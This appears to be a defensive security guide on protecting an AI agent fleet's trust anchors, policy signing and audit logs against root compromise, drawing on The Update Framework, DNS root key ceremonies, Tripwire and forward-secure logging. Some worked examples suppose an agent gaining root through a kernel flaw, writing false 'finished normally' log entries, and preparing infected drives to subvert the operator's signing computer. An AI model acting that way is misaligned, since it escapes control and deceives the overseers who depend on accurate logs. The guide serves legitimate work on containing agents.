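An attacker with root can replace the trust anchors on an agent's machine or on a verifier. An operator may therefore want to keep a spare copy of each anchor, or the private key that matches it, in air-gapped storage, which is equipment with no network connection.

| Kept offline | Must stay secret | What the operator gains |
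|---|---|---|
| The private signing key | Yes | Root on a networked machine can't sign new policies that the genuine anchor accepts |
| A reference copy of the anchor, or its hash | No | The operator can find out that a machine's copy has changed |

Keeping the operator's key and the reference copy offline does not stop an attacker with root on the running host, who can still replace the anchor or start the agent without the launcher. The key stays secret and the reference copy stays correct, but nothing on the machine uses either of them.

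Keeping the private key offline protects the operator's other machines. If 200 machines hold the same anchor, replacing it on one does not affect the other 199. If the key were on a networked server, even in an HSM, an attacker with root there could obtain one signature that all 200 would accept.

### The Update Framework

Keeping the signing key offline makes every signature slow to produce. The Update Framework, a design for distributing signed software, reduces this problem by dividing authority among several keys, so that only the less powerful ones have to be online. An operator can use it to distribute policies as well as programs.

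The comments in Docs.rs' *tough 0.23.0*, the source code of a client for the framework, define four required roles. The root role, called the "top role" here to avoid confusion with the root account, lists the keys for all the others. The targets role approves files. The snapshot role records the latest version of all the targets role's lists, and the timestamp role stops an attacker from replaying an old list whose signature is still valid.

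Each role has a threshold, the number of its keys that must sign. The Update Framework states that an attacker with fewer keys than the threshold can't compromise clients. According to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, every signed file also has an expiry date. An operator with 200 agent machines might choose these settings:

| Role | What it signs | Keys | Threshold | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
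| Top | The keys and thresholds of every role | Offline | 3 of 5 | 1 year |
| Targets | The hashes of approved policies | Offline | 2 of 3 | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The current version of the targets file | Online | 1 of 1 | 1 week |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | Online | 1 of 1 | 1 day |

Before starting an agent, the checking program would proceed as follows.

1. It fetches the timestamp file and checks its signature and expiry date.
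2. It fetches the snapshot file, whose hash must match the one in the timestamp file.
3. It fetches the version of the targets file that the snapshot file names, and checks for two valid signatures.
4. It hashes the policy and looks for that hash in the targets file.

It also rejects any file with a lower version number than one it has already accepted. The daily timestamp is needed because a policy's version number can't show whether a newer policy exists. An attacker on the network who blocks a new policy can replay yesterday's timestamp, but only until it expires.

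An attacker who becomes root on the server that distributes the policies and takes both online keys still can't approve a policy, since that requires two of the offline targets keys. Nmap's *tuf spec*, an old copy of the framework's specification, forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. But the attacker can hold back the operator's next policy and keep renewing the snapshot and timestamp for the current one. The machines won't reject the current policy until the targets file expires, which could take three months. An earlier expiry date would reduce the delay, but people would have to use the offline keys more often.

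The top role's keys need replacing occasionally too. *Tool release metadata v1*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes how a client moves from version *N* of the top file to version *N* + 1. The new file needs enough signatures to satisfy both the old file's rules and its own. A client that has missed several versions fetches them one at a time, up to 32 in one refresh, so the distributor must keep every old version available.

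This procedure fails if an attacker has enough of the old keys, because the attacker can then sign a rival version *N* + 1 that looks just as valid. FINOS says that recovery then requires a new top file delivered out of band, by a route that doesn't depend on the compromised keys.

The client starts from its first top file, its record of version numbers and its clock, which are all on its own machine. The framework therefore protects policies on their way to an agent's machine, but an attacker with root on that machine can change this starting point.

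### The DNS key ceremonies

The root zone of the Domain Name System (DNS), the top of the naming tree, has probably the best documented offline signing key. This key, called the key signing key (KSK), signs only a short list of other keys, called zone signing keys, which sign the zone's data. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for other computers, hold the public half of the KSK as their trust anchor.

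IANA, the body that manages the root zone, uses the KSK at supervised ceremonies. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, there are usually four a year, and each one typically signs the zone signing keys for a three-month period. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the rules:

- The private key stays in HSMs inside secure facilities, apart from encrypted backups.
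- Three of seven crypto officers must activate the HSM with their smartcards. The officers come from separate organisations with no affiliation to the companies that run the root zone.
- Reconstructing the key that protects the backups takes five of seven shares.
- No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days in the future.
- If staff lose track of a backup while distributing a new key, they must treat the key as compromised and never put it into use.

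Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so one ceremony has to produce a series of them with successive dates. A thief who copied a signature could use it for three weeks at most. Signing in advance lets the zone keep working between ceremonies while the KSK stays in a safe.

The same policy publishes the smartcards' PIN, 11223344. The protection comes from controlling the cards, which are kept in safe deposit boxes whose keys the officers hold. However, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open if the officers can't attend and a signature is about to expire. Staff who can open three boxes could presumably activate the key without any officers, so the three-of-seven rule depends partly on staff following procedure. Filming and signed statements are meant to expose misuse. IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth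 consecutive audit of the KSK without exceptions, which is good evidence that staff follow the procedure.

During the pandemic, IANA held two signings, in April 2020 and February 2021, that each covered nine months of keys. This reduced the need to gather people in one room, but it created signatures that someone could steal and use months later. IANA's current policy requires the operator to protect such signatures and withhold them until they are within 180 days of expiring.

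An agent's operator can copy the basic structure without the deposit boxes. Two small HSMs in separate safes and a rule that two people must be present would be a reasonable start.

### Changing the DNS anchor in October 2026

IANA replaced the KSK on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, announced that the switch had finished as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to the Japanese domain registry JPRS's notice *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) also confirms the change, the second since 2010.

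The full replacement takes about three years. The dates below come from IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA's list of ceremonies and JPRS.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key, KSK-2024 |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes it in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | It replaces KSK-2017 as the signing key |
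| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of KSK-2017 |
| 22 March 2027 | Planned removal of KSK-2017 from the root zone |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of KSK-2017's private key |

When a resolver that updates its trust anchors automatically finds a new key in the root zone with a valid signature from the current key, it waits 30 days before adding the new one. Hackaday points out that someone who managed to publish a false key would have to keep control for more than a month before resolvers trusted it.

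*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes how ICANN and Verisign tracked the new anchor's spread. Some resolvers report which anchors they hold, and more than 95 per cent of these had the new key about 500 days after it was published. This is weaker evidence about resolvers that don't send reports. The first change was due in October 2017, but the reports were so contradictory that the organisers postponed it for a year. They used the time to contact software developers who had neglected to include the new key and operators who weren't yet using it.

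Some resolvers also keep old anchors. In July 2026, about 3.5 per cent of reporting resolvers still held KSK-2010, which IANA had revoked more than seven years earlier. Keeping a retired anchor is harmless only while nobody else has its private key.

The method also conflicts with a read-only anchor file. Wessels and Arends advise administrators whose resolvers lack the new key to check that the resolver process can write to the directory containing the anchors. That access lets the resolver update its anchors, but it also lets an attacker who takes over the resolver install any key. For an agent, it is safer to have a separate program update the anchors under a different account, provided the agent can't write to anything that program runs.

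A planned key change can take 21 months from publication to use because the old key remains trustworthy and can sign the new one. After a theft, the operator can't wait that long or rely on the old key's signature. IANA partly prepares for this by publishing each new key about two years before its planned use, so that the new key can take over early. An agent's operator could likewise install a second anchor at set-up and keep its private key in a different safe. But if the checking program accepts ordinary policies under either anchor, a thief can forge them by stealing either key. It is better to let the second key only authorise a replacement for the first.

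### Comparing against a reference copy

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University wrote Tripwire, an early program that records the hashes of important files and later reports which files have changed. In a 1994 paper, they advised administrators to keep the hash database on read-only media, where an intruder with root access can't alter it.

The same advice works for a trust anchor, so the operator can put the reference copy on a write-once disc or a drive with a physical write-protect switch. Paper works too, since a hash is short enough to copy by hand. A read-only setting in the operating system isn't enough, because an attacker with root access can change it.

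Read-only media protect Tripwire's record of the files, but a compromised kernel can still give Tripwire false file contents when it compares the files with that record. The comparison therefore has to run from a clean system.

1. Before deployment, the operator calculates the reference hashes from the original installation files on a separate machine.
2. For each check, the operator shuts down the agent's machine and connects its disk, read-only, to a clean computer.
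3. The clean computer hashes the anchor, the checking program, its libraries, the launcher and the other protected files, then compares the results with the reference.
4. The operator investigates every difference that a known update doesn't explain.

Starting the suspect machine from a clean disc avoids its installed kernel, but the machine's firmware still runs first. Moving the disk to another machine avoids that firmware too. With a virtual machine, the host can copy the virtual disk and send the copy elsewhere for examination, so frequent checks are practical.

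Even a full comparison covers only what is on the disk at that moment. If the operator compares once a month, an attacker who replaces the anchor just after one comparison can use the replacement for almost a month before the next.

### What offline storage costs

Revocation is slow when the necessary key is in a safe. IANA's policy requires it to be able to hold a ceremony with at least 30 days' notice, which is fine for routine signing but too long to leave a dangerous agent policy in force. An operator can sign a very restrictive emergency policy in advance and keep it ready. This policy would block all network access and let the agent write only to its workspace. Someone who stole it could disrupt the agent but not give it more access. The emergency policy needs a high version number, and the next ordinary policy needs a higher one. A credential broker on another machine can usually cut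 off an agent faster than a new policy can.

Keeping equipment offline also cuts it off from revocation notices. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) notes that importing software into an air-gapped site separates it from the online registry's policies and audit logs, which increases the need for signatures that people can check offline. But a valid signature doesn't show whether the publisher has since withdrawn the program, so somebody has to bring revocation lists into the site as well.

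A reference copy can go stale in the same way. If the operator changes the anchor but forgets to replace the disc in the safe, the next comparison will falsely indicate tampering. Worse, an administrator may restore the retired key, thinking this repairs the machine. Each reference copy should carry a date and a version number, and the operator should destroy outdated copies.

People make other mistakes in procedures they rarely perform, such as losing cards, forgetting who holds the second safe key or signing the wrong file. IANA requires a yearly inventory in which every holder of a recovery share proves that they still have it. Equipment also ages. According to Wessels and Arends, IANA never put the key it generated in 2023 into use because the manufacturer had ended support for the HSMs.

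Removable media can carry an attack to an offline computer. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread partly through infected USB drives and exploited a Windows flaw that let it run when a user merely viewed the drive's contents. An agent with root could prepare a drive in a similar way if the operator carried files from its machine to the signing computer. The infected signing computer might then display a harmless policy while signing a different one, or copy an unprotected private key onto the drive for the operator to carry back to the agent's machine.

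It is safest never to bring media back from the agent's machine. The operator can write the policy on another computer, carry it to the signing computer on a new disc and send the signed result to the agent over the network. The signing computer should accept only short text files in a fixed format and run nothing from the disc. An HSM can keep the key from leaving the signing computer even if that computer is infected, but the signer still needs a trustworthy display.

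### Recovering after root compromise

After a root compromise, responders usually isolate the machine, preserve evidence, revoke the machine's credentials, rebuild it, reinstall the anchor and issue new keys, in that order. They at first assume that the private signing key, which is kept offline, is safe.

An attacker with root access can undo any isolation the machine applies to itself, so the operator should cut the machine's connections at a network switch or, for a virtual machine, on the host. If the agent takes physical or financial actions, such as placing orders, the operator should also disable it at the services that accept them. Switching off the power right away would stop the agent but also erase the machine's memory, where an investigator might find the attacker's tools. Pausing a virtual machine stops the agent and keeps the memory.

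Next, the operator collects evidence of how and when the attacker became root, because the rebuild will destroy it. The operator copies the memory and then the disk, records the hashes of both copies and stores them elsewhere. On a physical machine, any program that copies the memory runs under the suspect kernel, so its output may be false. The date of the compromise determines which backups, patches and signatures the operator can still trust.

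The operator shouldn't wait for a long disk copy to finish before revoking the agent's passwords and access keys. The attacker may already have copied them to another computer, and isolating the original machine won't stop their use there. The operator has to cancel them at each service that accepts them and end any open sessions, since a session can continue after the password that started it is cancelled. One person can do this while another preserves the evidence.

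Rebuilding the system takes longer than cleaning it but is safer, because an attacker with root can hide changes anywhere on the disk, and cleaning requires the operator to find all of them. To rebuild, the operator erases the disk and installs everything from known-good media, whose hashes or signatures someone has checked on another computer. The operator should also reinstall the firmware from a trusted source, or replace the hardware if that isn't possible. The operator must fix the flaw that let the attacker in before reconnecting the machine to the network. For the agent's memory and notes, the best available source is a protected backup from before the intrusion, though a person should still read it.

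The operator restores the anchor from the offline reference copy, never from the compromised machine or its recent backups. The operator sets the anchor's owner, permissions and directory before the agent first runs, then checks its hash against a second copy.

New keys come last because the attacker could have copied any created earlier on the old system. The rebuilt machine generates its own private keys, and the services register the matching public keys. The operator then signs a policy with a higher version number and starts the agent. If the signing key never left its safe, neither it nor the anchor on the other 199 machines needs replacing. Those machines still need inspecting, because the attacker may have used stolen passwords to reach them.

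If the attacker has stolen the signing key as well, the operator must generate a new pair before reinstalling the anchor, and replace the anchor on every machine. IANA has a procedure for this case. When its officers and at least one facility are available, staff do the following:

1. Tell the officers that a ceremony is needed and choose the algorithm and key length.
2. Arrange to film the event.
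3. Destroy the existing key, if possible.
4. Generate a new key in another HSM and use it to sign the zone signing keys.
5. Publish the new trust anchor.
6. Replace all compromised hardware as soon as possible.

The thief still has the stolen key after the operator destroys their own copy, so machines that keep the old anchor remain exposed. The operator of a fleet of agents can't safely use the stolen key to sign a message introducing its replacement, so they have to deliver the new anchor by another route, such as a visit to each machine or a management connection with separate credentials. IANA can't visit every resolver, so it has to rely on publication and public announcements.

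### Logs that root can't rewrite

An attacker with root can delete the log entries that would show when the attack began. A forward-secure log makes changes to entries written before the compromise detectable. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces the idea to a 1999 scheme by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, which changes the key after each entry.

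The auditor chooses a secret key *K*₀, stores a copy offline and gives another to the logging program. For each entry *L*ⱼ, the program computes a tag

*t*ⱼ = HMAC(*K*ⱼ, *L*ⱼ),

then calculates the next key, *K*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*K*ⱼ), and erases *K*ⱼ. H is a one-way function, so anyone with *K*ⱼ can calculate later keys but not earlier ones.

Suppose an agent uses a kernel flaw to become root at 10:08.

| Time | Entry | Key for its tag | Can the attacker forge the tag? |
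|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | *L*₀: launcher starts the agent under policy 8 | *K*₀, now erased | No |
| 10:05 | *L*₁: agent downloads a program | *K*₁, now erased | No |
| 10:07 | *L*₂: program causes a kernel error | *K*₂, now erased | No |
| 10:08 | Attacker becomes root and finds *K*₃ in memory | | |
| 10:09 | *L*₃: "agent finished normally" | *K*₃ | Yes |
| 10:10 | *L*₄: "no errors found" | *K*₄ = H(*K*₃) | Yes |

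To remove the kernel error from *L*₂, the attacker would need *K*₂, which they could get from *K*₃ only by reversing H. The auditor starts from *K*₀, recalculates every key and finds any altered entry. Deleting *L*₂ and moving the later entries up also fails, because the entry in its place would have a tag made with the wrong key. But *L*₃ and *L*₄ are false and still pass every check. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) states that one cannot expect any protection after the time of compromise.

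*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) points out that there is only a short time between the log entry about an attack and the attacker gaining root. Its design therefore changes the key immediately after each entry, so that the key for the entry about the attack is gone before the attacker can read it. The design assumes that the attacker can't read secrets in kernel memory before becoming root. The operator must also make sure that no old key survives in a memory snapshot or a backup.

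Another approach replaces the sequence of calculated keys with a single long random key. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes SealFS, which for each log entry uses a fresh piece of a key stored in an HSM and then destroys that piece. The auditor needs a second copy of the whole key, which can be put into storage before the machine starts work. The auditor can then check one entry without recalculating every earlier key, but the key eventually runs out.

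The attacker can still delete the end of a log. In the example, removing *L*₁ and *L*₂ leaves a valid log that stops at 10:00. A combined tag that covers all the entries so far can reveal this, provided the program erases the previous combined tag each time it makes a new one. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* describes an attacker who also crashes the machine, so that the missing entries look like an ordinary loss of unsaved data. Its remedy is to change one of the keys at random intervals, which limits the attacker's chance of restoring an earlier state of the log.

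Sending each entry to another machine as the program writes it is simpler and also protects against deletion. An attacker with root on the agent's machine can stop the flow or send false entries, but can't change what has already arrived, as long as the log server accepts only additions and has different administrators. The agent's machine should number its entries and send one every minute even when nothing has happened, so that silence triggers an alarm. An attacker who keeps sending normal-looking entries will avoid that alarm. Entries not yet sent are also at risk, so forward-secure tags remain useful for the copy on the machine's disk.

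The log server's own administrator can alter its records undetected unless someone else holds a commitment to them, such as a hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects its logs with hashes but requires users to trust Amazon, a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* instead anchors agents' audit trails on a blockchain. As in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the protection covers only entries made before the compromise, because an attacker can write false entries afterward and the blockchain will preserve them too.
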